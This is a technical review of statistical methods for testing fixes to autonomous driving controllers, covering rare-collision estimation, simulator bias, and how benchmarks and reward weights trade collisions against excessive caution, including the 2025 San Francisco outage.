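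The experiment is well designed. For each dataset, the researchers trained on 5,000 scenarios and tested on a separate 1,000. Each controller drove the same 1,000 test scenarios before and after repair, in traffic that reacted to it, and the researchers compared the results with a paired test. They reported separate results for reaching the destination and for safety cost, a score that rises with every crash or departure from the road.

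Measuring success rate and safety cost separately was valuable because the two often moved in opposite directions. Only two of the ten combinations of algorithm and dataset improved significantly on both measures. In three others, one measure improved significantly while the other became significantly worse. For example, the forecast raised the success rate of an algorithm called TRPOPID on nuPlan from 52% to 71%, but more than doubled its average safety cost, from 2.49 to 5.17. A company that required only a higher success rate would have released the more dangerous controller.

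The analysis is weaker because it does not correct for multiple comparisons. Keswani and Bhattacharyya made 20 comparisons on the datasets used for training and another 20 after moving controllers from one dataset to the other, all with a significance cut-off of 0.05. Even if the forecast had no effect, they could expect about two significant results. They argue that no correction is needed because each algorithm is a separate question. That is defensible for someone who has already chosen an algorithm, but not for someone using the table to choose the best one. The largest differences would still be significant after a correction.

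The paper's effect sizes are harder to defend. It defines effect size as r = |z| ÷ √n, where *n* is the sample size, and calls anything above 0.5 large. With the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm on the Waymo data, the success rate rose from 81% to 90%, a net gain of 90 scenarios in 1,000. Even if the forecast had turned no successes into failures, z would be 90 ÷ √90, or 9.5, and r would be 0.30. The paper reports 0.85. The calculation may have used the number of scenarios whose result changed as *n*, instead of all 1,000. If so, the figure measures how one-sided the changes were and would be just as large if the forecast had affected only a handful of scenarios. Reporting the counts of repairs and regressions, which the paired results already contained, would have avoided the confusion.

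The 1,000 pairs also can't show how much the result depends on chance in training. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, addresses this by training with three random seeds and giving an interval for the effect of each design choice. For instance, removing one block of extra training examples raised the score by 0.033 (interval 0.014 to 0.054). The study reports the effects of four other changes on the score as "not resolved" and does not treat those changes as harmless. Each of the four also added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car scored zero through its own fault, which the average score alone would not have shown.

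## Estimating rare collision rates in simulation

Many of the experiments above used test sets filled with hazards, so their results do not measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, a tester needs simulated traffic in which hazards are as rare as on real roads. A good controller hardly ever crashes in such traffic, so the tester learns nothing new from almost every run.

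### Why plain random simulation is slow

The plain method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws traffic at random from a model of ordinary driving, runs the controller in it and counts the crashes. If the probability of a crash per run is θ, then *N* runs produce about Nθ crashes, with a standard deviation of about √(Nθ). The relative error is the second figure divided by the first, so a relative error of *h* requires

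N ≈ 1 ÷ (θ × h²).

Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are. If the controller crashes in one run in 10,000, that means a million runs. At ten seconds per run, this is 116 days of simulated driving, which many computers working in parallel can finish quickly. If it crashes in one run in 1.8 million, the rough figure for reported Waymo crashes in the last section, it needs 180 million runs, or 57 years of simulated driving. Comparing two versions takes even more, because showing a 20% cut in a rate that low would require about 500 million runs of each version.

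### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events commoner in the test than on the road, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular run *x* in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The crash rate is the sum of p(x) over all the runs that end in a crash. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

θ = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)].

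The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the test traffic, in which each crash counts as the run's weight, p(x) ÷ q(x), instead of 1. To estimate the crash rate, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs.

In an invented example, a cyclist rides alongside in 1 in 1,000 right turns, and the controller hits the cyclist in 2% of those. The true rate is 20 collisions per million turns, and 10,000 plain runs would probably produce none. If the tester instead puts a cyclist in half of the runs, those 5,000 turns produce about 100 collisions, each with a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. The weights add up to 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ 10,000 is 20 per million, the true rate. Plain simulation would need five million runs to produce as many collisions.

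A bad choice of test traffic can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the controller also hits a pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 turns without a cyclist, which raises the true rate to about 120 per million. The tester doesn't know this and puts a cyclist in 99.9% of the runs. Only ten runs have no cyclist, and each has a weight of 999. In about 999 tests out of 1,000, none of those ten runs ends in a collision, and the estimate is close to 20 per million. It also looks precise because it is based on some 200 cyclist collisions. In the remaining test, a single pedestrian collision raises the estimate to nearly 100,000 per million. The method is unbiased, since the average over many such tests is correct, but a company runs the test once and will most likely get the low estimate.

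If the tester never simulates turns without a cyclist, the estimate is wrong even on average. A common precaution is to draw half the runs from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 2. This reduces efficiency by at most half and prevents an unexpected crash from dominating the estimate.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many tools for testing driving systems look only for crashes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, which starts from simulated drives that ended safely. It finds moments when another road user came close to the car's path, cuts a short clip around each, and reruns the clip with a small change, such as a different vehicle model or a random steering angle for the other vehicle. Foresee exposed 128.7% more failures than a search that assessed risk at random,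 and was 2.49 times as fast.

Both searches tested the same driving systems, so the larger number of failures reflects a better search, not worse driving. Similarly, if engineers testing a fix found 40 crashes in the incumbent with last year's tool and 90 in the candidate with this year's, those counts are not evidence that the candidate crashes more. They also cannot weight the crashes afterwards to correct for this unless they know how often each altered scenario occurs in real traffic.

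Some faults cause failures so rarely that removing them hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix that removes a hundred such faults but adds one that causes a failure every month makes the system less reliable.

Searches are still useful for finding regressions. One plausible scenario that the candidate fails and the incumbent passes proves that a regression exists, and engineers can then estimate how often it would occur. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because the zero-failure bound from the section on exposure applies only to randomly drawn runs, which a search does not use.

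### OpenPilot in 2019

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) estimated a failure rate for OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance software, which is not an ADS because a human driver has to supervise it. They ran it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on about a kilometre of motorway with five other vehicles. They varied the weather, starting positions and driver behaviour from run to run. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

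Norden and colleagues found the failures by multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. The procedure starts with runs drawn from ordinary traffic, discards those below a danger threshold, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. The alterations are chosen so that the runs keep the distribution that ordinary traffic would have among runs at least that dangerous. The procedure then repeats with a stricter threshold. If one run in ten passes the threshold at each of four stages, the probability of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but no stage requires waiting for an event rarer than 1 in 10. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures and used it to draw new runs for importance sampling.

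The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, or 1 in 1,250 miles at the average speed. For dangerous events, the complete method had about 1/100 the variance of plain simulation with the same number of runs. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten, but it did worse than plain simulation for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The researchers checked their estimates against 160,000 plain runs. At the measured rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the check has an error of around 25%.

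The rate applies to OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. CARLA did not model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, so a real car might have avoided some of these crashes. The simulation also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver looks away.

The failures were probably more useful to engineers than the rate. Many occurred in heavy rain or direct sunlight, and rain failures were typically twice as likely as sunlight ones. In one crash, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner used the average of the possible positions and accelerated into that car. Testing either component alone would have missed this fault. Norden and colleagues suggest making the planner more conservative when uncertainty is high, but this could also make the car brake unnecessarily in bad weather.

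### Traffic trained to be dangerous

On longer drives among many vehicles, a tester has to choose which vehicle does something dangerous, and when. A run's weight is then the product of the weights of its altered steps. If the test makes each of 100 successive manoeuvres 10% more likely than in real traffic, the run's weight is 0.00007. Because the weights multiply, a few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate.

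Altering only a few steps avoids much of this problem. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres. In most moments of a drive, nothing a nearby car does could lead to a crash, so these moments add only noise to the training. Dense reinforcement learning removes them from the training data. Training only on safety-critical data lets a test vehicle meet more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). The method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times as efficient.

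Which moments are critical depends on how the car under test behaves, which the tester doesn't yet know. The software therefore uses a model of a human driver in the car's place to calculate which manoeuvres are likely to cause a crash. If the real controller handles sudden lane changes well but fails at roundabouts, the test may still focus mostly on lane changes. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a method that adapts the traffic to each car by learning corrections only for critical situations where the model and the real controller differ widely. This was more efficient than the unadapted method in overtaking scenarios, though the study covers only simplified driving with a limited set of positions, speeds and actions. Adapting the traffic matters when testing fixes because each revised controller can behave differently from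 the last one tested.

### Autoware at Mcity

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used dangerous traffic of this kind to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. They ran two tests in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

The Driver Licensing Test covers 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Each scenario has between 33 and 84 cases, weighted toward the more dangerous ones. Testers run every case three times, and a controller fails the whole scenario if it collides in any run. Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. It failed 224 of the 723 cases, including all 51 in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. These counts identify cases Autoware could not handle, but they can't be used to estimate its crash rate because the researchers chose the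 cases to cover different levels of risk, not to match their frequency in traffic.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate for Autoware, which drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track in traffic where, at critical moments, one vehicle at a time became much more likely to do something dangerous. After weighting to correct for this added danger, the crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles, compared with one every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. Plain simulation would have needed only about 33,000 miles to produce 100 Autoware crashes, but it would need about 33 million for a controller near the human rate, which makes importance sampling essential for such controllers.

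The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the researchers had used the same records to set how often simulated drivers fail to notice things, so the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. It doesn't show how these drivers would react to a car that brakes where people don't. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, bypassing its perception software, so Autoware's crash rate doesn't reflect any mistakes in detecting other road users.

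The long drives exposed faults that fixed scenarios could easily miss. At one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck trying to replan its path around an encroaching vehicle, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it.

The crash rate might not have shown that improvement. Liu and colleagues excluded runs in which the car got stuck, so a version that avoids crashes by stopping permanently isn't penalized. Fixing that behavior could even raise the measured rate, because a car that no longer gets stuck continues into traffic, where it can crash. A comparison of two versions therefore has to report the excluded runs for each.

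### Statistical model checking on Racetrack

Model checking determines whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property, such as that a car never hits a wall. Exhaustive model checking examines every state the system can reach, which is impossible for large models. Statistical model checking instead runs the model many times at random and estimates the probability that the property holds. In deep statistical model checking, which Mazouni and colleagues review, a neural network chooses the actions.

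Its developers tried it on Racetrack, a simple task in which a car must cross a grid to the finish without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can raise or lower the car's speed by one unit, or leave it unchanged, in each of two directions, which gives nine actions. Each action has a 20% chance of having no effect, as if the road were slippery. The software starts the car at rest in each square of the track and estimates its chance of reaching the finish safely.

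Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, the network's average score and overall chance of reaching the finish rose slightly, but in an area near the start, its chance of reaching the finish fell below 25%. This regression did not appear in the training curve, but the map of results showed engineers where the network needed more training.

The guarantee was that each estimate would be within 0.01 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. A standard bound gives the number of runs that are always enough for an error of ε and a permitted chance κ of exceeding it:

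N = ln(2 ÷ κ) ÷ (2ε²).

With ε at 0.01 and κ at 0.05, this is about 18,400 runs. A margin of 0.01 is fine for a network that often crashes, but it is too wide to distinguish a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of that probability would take 18 billion runs by the same formula. A calculation suited to rare events reduces this to about four million, still a lot for one starting square. The 95% confidence level also applies to each square separately, so on a map with hundreds of squares, some estimates will probably be off by more than the margin.

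Most importantly, the guarantee applies only to the model. Mazouni and colleagues note that the method needs a formal, executable model of the task. In Racetrack, the model is the task itself, with no other traffic and no cameras. For a real car, someone has to describe how pedestrians and drivers behave, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes in that description.

### Repeating the search on the candidate

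Testing the candidate on scenarios found by searching for the incumbent's failures biases the comparison in the candidate's favor. The search selects scenarios that the incumbent handles badly, and the candidate may fail in different ones.

In the right-turn example, suppose the incumbent's only fault is hitting cyclists, at 20 collisions per million turns. Retraining cuts these to 2 per million, but the candidate now hits a pedestrian in 1 in 10,000 of the turns without a cyclist. Its true collision rate is about 102 per million turns, five times the incumbent's. If the tester includes a cyclist in 99.9% of the runs, the test will almost always show a tenfold improvement.

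Now suppose that a search on the candidate reveals the new fault. A pedestrian steps off the kerb in 1% of the turns without a cyclist, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. The tester can divide 10,000 runs equally between turns with a cyclist, turns with such a pedestrian and all other turns. The candidate then has about 33 pedestrian collisions, each with a weight of 0.03.

| | Incumbent, per million turns | Candidate, per million turns |
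|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20 | 102 |
| Usual estimate from traffic tuned to the incumbent | 20 | 2 |
| Average estimate after searching both versions | 20 | 102 |

This method also works with paired comparisons, because both versions can drive the same weighted runs. Each run in which only one version collides adds its weight to or subtracts it from the estimated difference in collision rates, so one new collision in a common situation can outweigh many avoided collisions in rare ones.

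In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) trained networks to follow another car on a straight road. They searched for dangerous scenarios, retrained the networks with these added, and repeated the process for three generations. Each search used 8,192 simulations. For the final test, they ran new searches on all the retrained networks and drew 1,000 risky scenarios from the results.

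| Search used to find extra training scenarios | Collisions in the 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 328 |
| Plain random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation (a fitted model picks the next scenario to try) | 137 |
| Cross-entropy (sampling shifts step by step towards failures) | 105 |
| Multilevel splitting | 27 |

All the networks were tested on the same scenarios, and the gap between 182 and 27 collisions is far larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. But the repeated evaluations don't measure how much training the networks again would change the result. The 1,000 scenarios were chosen for their risk, so 27 collisions do not imply a 2.7% crash rate in ordinary driving.

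A conventional rule-based driver model had no collisions in the 1,000 scenarios, so a fairly simple formula could avoid every crash that the networks had. But the model's average time-to-collision was shorter than theirs. Ranking the controllers by that near-miss measure would have put the rule-based model last, even though it was the only one that never crashed.

### When the simulator is wrong

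All these methods estimate the crash rate inside the simulator, and more runs bring the estimate closer to that rate, whether or not it is the real one. Zhao and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. If θₛ and θᵣ are the true failure probabilities in simulation and on the road, and a hat marks an estimate, then

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ).

The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink with more data. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce. Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which a simulator meets if the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε with confidence above 1 − α.

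In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated confidence that the true rates differ by less than two percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs also yields a slightly higher near-miss rate, and the confidence rises to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its rate rises to 2.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, so if the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, no number of extra simulated runs would have raised the confidence to 95%.

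The certified simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a collision rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only the sampling error in simulation. Applying the two-point tolerance, which is nearly 14 times as wide, would give a range from 0.8% to 4.8%. If a fix is meant to lower the rate from 3% to 2.5%, the error of a simulator certified to this tolerance could be several times the expected reduction.

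A bad simulator can also pass a comparison with a small road sample. If 500 real scenarios contain no crashes, a simulator in which cars cannot crash will match their crash rate exactly. Even when the rates match for good reason, they may result from different failures. Zhao and colleagues add that the measure should weight errors unequally, since a simulated crash that would never happen on the road may be tolerable, but a hazard missing from the simulation can be catastrophic.

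Comparing two versions in the same simulator can remove some of this bias. The measured difference between them equals the true difference plus the difference between their biases, so an error that adds the same amount to both rates cancels out. An error that scales both rates equally changes the difference but preserves the ratio. Suppose that the incumbent cuts across 20 cyclists per 100,000 miles and the candidate 12. If the simulator contains half as many cyclists as the real streets, the simulated rates will be 10 and 6. The candidate's rate is still 0.6 times the incumbent's, although the absolute gain has halved from 8 to 4. The company can therefore still tell whether the fix reduces this failure.

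The error does not cancel when the fix changes how much the car depends on the faulty part of the simulator. Suppose the candidate avoids cyclists by braking more often, and real drivers behind it sometimes react too late. Real rear-end crashes rise from 2 to 14 per 100,000 miles, and total crashes rise 18%, from 22 to 26. If simulated drivers always stop in time, the simulated total falls 40%, from 20 to 12. Overestimating tyre grip would also favour the candidate, because it relies on hard braking more than the incumbent does. A track test like Waymo's can check the braking, but not how drivers behind react.

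A simulator can also fail to show a real improvement. The Mcity simulation bypassed Autoware's perception, so a fix that helped the cameras detect cyclists would not have changed the crash rate. A company that required an improvement in that test would have rejected the fix.

Engineers can find errors that do not cancel by varying the doubtful parts of the simulator and repeating the comparison. If the candidate still has the lower collision rate when the road is slippery and the drivers behind are slow to react, its advantage probably doesn't depend on the exact settings. In the invented example, giving the drivers behind realistic reaction times would reveal the 12 extra rear-end crashes.

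## Measuring and penalising excessive caution

A test that counts only collisions doesn't detect excessive caution. A car that never leaves its parking space passes because it hits nothing. More testing doesn't expose the problem, because every extra hour without a collision strengthens the evidence that the car is safe. A fix that makes the car stop for every bicycle also looks better on this test than it should.

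Much of the harm from excess caution falls on other people. A driver may run into the car ahead if it brakes unexpectedly on an empty road. A car stopped in a lane holds up buses and fire engines and strands its passengers. It is uncertain how many rear-end crashes needless stops cause. In most of the 21 San Francisco crashes that Jäger and colleagues examined, another vehicle had hit a Waymo car standing in traffic. Cars usually have a good reason to stand in traffic, so excess caution can explain only some of these crashes.

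### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars freezing mid-ride. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

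The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

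A harmless precaution can cause a traffic jam if cars have to queue for remote help. Suppose 20 remote workers each need a minute per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. Cars hardly wait if 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and a car that joins it after an hour will wait 15 minutes. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay, because the car would stop only briefly.

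Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the outage zone, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the zone. SFCTA's figure must therefore count stoppages, about two per car.

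People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Riders were also affected because Waymo did not immediately cancel trips under way.

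In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three is a small share of 1,593, but the delayed ambulance shows that a measure of excess caution must include how long a car stops and whom it blocks. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

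Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". But if the cars request fewer checks, they will sometimes go when a remote worker would have told them to wait. Testers therefore need to count both collisions and stops at dark signals. Waymo's account includes no figures for either.

### Which stops are needless

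To distinguish excess caution from necessary stops, such as one for a real pedestrian, testers need a standard for what the car should have done. They can compare its progress with that of the human driver who recorded the scene. In simulation, they can also check whether the danger that made the car brake was real.

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for both. The planner, developed partly at the carmaker XPENG, includes a learned critic that estimates whether a proposed movement will lead to a collision within a few seconds. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the planner must propose another movement. A lower threshold makes the car more cautious. The table shows results on recorded Waymo traffic, with up to five corrections at each step.

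| Critic's threshold | Warnings that were correct | Collisions it warned of | Collision rate | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 2.00% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 1.47% | 77.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 prevents 32 collisions in 10,000 runs and loses as much progress as 45 complete runs, or 1.4 runs per collision prevented. Lowering it further to 0.70 prevents another 21 collisions but loses the progress of about 1,670 more runs, or 80 per collision, because four out of five warnings are then false. Guo and colleagues consider 0.75 the best compromise. Few people would disagree if the collisions are scrapes, but losing the progress of 80 runs might be justified if it prevents a death.

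### A weight in the training reward

Engineers can penalise caution during training through the rewards they set in reinforcement learning. The ratio between the reward for arriving and the penalty for a collision determines how much risk is worth taking.

A learned controller's caution can depend heavily on the collision penalty used in training. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to turn left at a simulated junction without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian. The network could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. It received 1 point for completing the turn, lost between 1 and 5 points for a collision and, in some versions, lost a small amount at each time step. A collision penalty of 1.5 points gave the safest controller that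 still crossed in a reasonable time. With a penalty of 5 points, the car stayed at its starting position.

Simple arithmetic would not have predicted this. Leaving out the cost of time, a car that stands still earns 0. If it tries to turn and collides with probability *p*, and a collision costs *k* points, it earns on average

(1 − p) − kp, which is positive when p < 1 ÷ (1 + k).

With *k* at 5, trying to cross is worthwhile as long as the chance of a collision is below 17%. A hand-written controller collided in only 3.6% of runs, so a network that had learned to drive that well would have gained by moving. The network probably never learned to drive that well. Early in training it acts largely at random and collides often, so it can learn to avoid moving before it learns to cross safely. Engineers therefore have to train the controller to find out what a given weight does, because they can't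 predict it from the size of the collision penalty alone.

Bouton and colleagues took safety out of the reward. They first calculated which actions would keep the probability of a collision-free turn above 99.99%, then rewarded the network for speed while letting it choose only among those actions. This controller had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took 28 time steps on average. A conventionally trained one took 22 but collided in 0.96% of runs. The calculation required a complete model of the junction, which was feasible with one car and one pedestrian but would be much harder on a real street.

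Guo and colleagues used a simpler reward for their planner. A run without a collision scores its progress relative to the human driver's, up to 1, and a run with a collision scores −1. They included progress because a planner rewarded only for avoiding collisions might creep along. A collision scores 2 points less than a perfect run and standing still scores 1 point less, so one collision counts as much as two runs without progress. That is a small penalty for a crash, though a larger one would increase the risk of a planner that barely moves. Their network also starts by imitating human drivers and is penalised for straying far from that behaviour, which should reduce this risk.

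### Scores that multiply safety by progress

Benchmarks have to make the same trade-off when they reduce a drive to one number. The closed-loop score of nuPlan, the dataset and simulator that Guan and Li used for the recoverability edit, is

C × A × D × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2F) ÷ 16.

The letters outside the brackets are multipliers, and any of them can reduce the score to zero. *C* measures whether the car avoids causing collisions, *A* whether it stays on the drivable area, and *D* whether it drives in the right direction. *M* is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance and 1 otherwise. The terms inside the brackets are safe time-to-collision (*T*), progress (*P*), keeping to the speed limit (*S*) and comfort (*F*), each between 0 and 1. Researchers still used this score in 2026. With *D* and *M* set to 1, the average component values that Guo and colleagues report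 for their planner give a score of 91.1 out of 100, close to the published 91.2.

NAVSIM, the benchmark of planned trajectories described earlier, originally used a shorter formula:

C × A × (5T + 5P + 2F) ÷ 12.

It has no equivalent of *M*. A car that starts at rest and stays there, in a scene where it could have driven on, gets full marks for everything except progress, and scores 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. The second version of the benchmark, from 2025, uses an extended score:

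C × A × D × L × (5T + 5P + 2K + 2F + 2E) ÷ 16,

where *L* is for obeying traffic lights, *K* for keeping to the lane and *E* for comfort across successive plans. It also excuses a fault if the human driver committed the same one. The parked car now scores 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. Adding more rules that a stationary car can't break raised its score, because progress now makes up 31% of the weighted average instead of 42%. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

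Each formula implies a trade-off between collisions and lack of progress. In the original NAVSIM score, a collision with another road user takes the full point from an otherwise perfect run and a complete lack of progress takes 5 ÷ 12 of a point, so one collision counts as much as 2.4 runs without progress. In the second version, it counts as much as 3.2 such runs. In nuPlan, a car that barely moves scores zero, the same as one that has hit somebody. These trade-offs follow from weights that the benchmarks' designers chose, and a company that uses such a score to accept or reject fixes adopts them too.

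### Raising a safety threshold on 34 routes

*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents software that supervises an existing driving network without retraining it. The software rates each planned trajectory with an adapted version of the NAVSIM score and rejects those below a threshold. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model suggests a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. If no suggested manoeuvre passes the check either, the car brakes.

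The researchers tried six thresholds on 34 routes from Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards. A route timed out if the car had not finished after 180 seconds, by which time it was stationary or nearly so. The paper gives collisions per route, which convert to these counts:

| Threshold | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
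| 0.43 (chosen) | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

Raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 prevents one collision and adds six timeouts, so the stricter setting is better only if one collision is worse than six timeouts. Raising it from 0.43 to 0.84 prevents two collisions and adds ten timeouts, or five per collision prevented. Taken at face value, the table shows that 0.60 is never the best of the three settings. If a collision is less bad than five timeouts, 0.43 is best, and if it is worse, 0.84 is best.

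The scoring formula rewards progress, so using it with a strict pass mark probably contributes to the timeouts. A plan to wait makes no progress and scores at most 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. It can pass if the mark is 0.43 but not if it is 0.60. At 0.84, even a plan that is perfect in every other respect has to average at least 3.1 metres per second. A car that should edge slowly past an obstacle can then have all its plans rejected, which makes it brake.

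These routes can't establish much about collisions. The two collisions at 0.43 and one at 0.60 are the most even split that three collisions allow, so the two settings could be equally safe. The jump from two collisions at 0.43 to five at 0.45 is presumably luck, since such a small change in the threshold affects few plans. Zero collisions on 34 routes is compatible with a true rate of about one in 12. By the formula from the section on exposure, showing that 0.60 halves the collision rate would take about 630 routes per setting, and Fail2Drive has only 200.

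The evidence on timeouts is stronger. The increase from 2 to 8 timeouts has a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11 in a paired test, depending on whether the same routes timed out at both settings. The increase from 2 to 12 has a p-value of at most 0.013. So a very strict threshold makes the car get stuck more often, but how many collisions it prevents remains unclear. The researchers also claim only that 0.43 was the best of the six settings on these routes.

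A larger experiment on all 200 routes shows the trade-off more clearly, because the researchers added the parts of the system one at a time:

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the trajectory check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better object detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

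The trajectory check prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that rejects its own plans and has no alternative stops. Better detection improved both figures, because it revealed obstacles the network had missed and removed ones that didn't exist. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars moving again, but collisions nearly tripled. Over 200 routes, there were about 19 more successes and 19 more collisions. The overall driving score rose from 76 to 80, so someone who looked only at the score would have seen an improvement.

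The simulator also paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took about four seconds. Real traffic would not pause, so a car that waited for the model would add to the needless stops, much like the cars in San Francisco waiting for a remote worker.

### A guard that only slows the car

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a simpler safeguard on the same routes. Their guard sits between a trained network and the car's controls and applies five written rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. For a hazard at distance *d*, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop,

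v = √(2ad),

where *a* is the braking rate. If the car is going faster, the guard brakes. Otherwise it changes the network's command only as far as the rules require. It can't suggest a way round an obstacle, so apart from limiting the steering, all it can do is slow the car.

Fail2Drive has 100 routes with familiar-looking hazards and 100 matching routes where the hazards look different or are arranged differently. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Its success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without a serious infraction.

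| | Familiar hazards | Unfamiliar hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score without the guard | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Driving score with the guard | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Success rate without the guard | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Success rate with the guard | 92.3% | 81.3% |

On unfamiliar hazards, the guard raised the success rate by 15% (10.6 percentage points) but the driving score by only 0.6%. It reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. Across the three categories, this is about 12 fewer collisions per 100 routes, while timeouts rose by 5 to 8 per 100. The guard therefore added less than one timeout per collision avoided, which is far better than the six in the AutoAgent0 sweep.

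Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the small change in driving score to the way the score is calculated. In their view, it penalises a stalled route as heavily as a collision, and a car that crashes late in its route can outscore one that waited for a gap that never came. The formula in CARLA, the simulator that Fail2Drive uses, supports their view. Hitting another vehicle normally multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that does so and then finishes the route scores 60. A car that stops halfway and times out gets 50 for distance, multiplied by 0.7 for the timeout, which is 35. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome.

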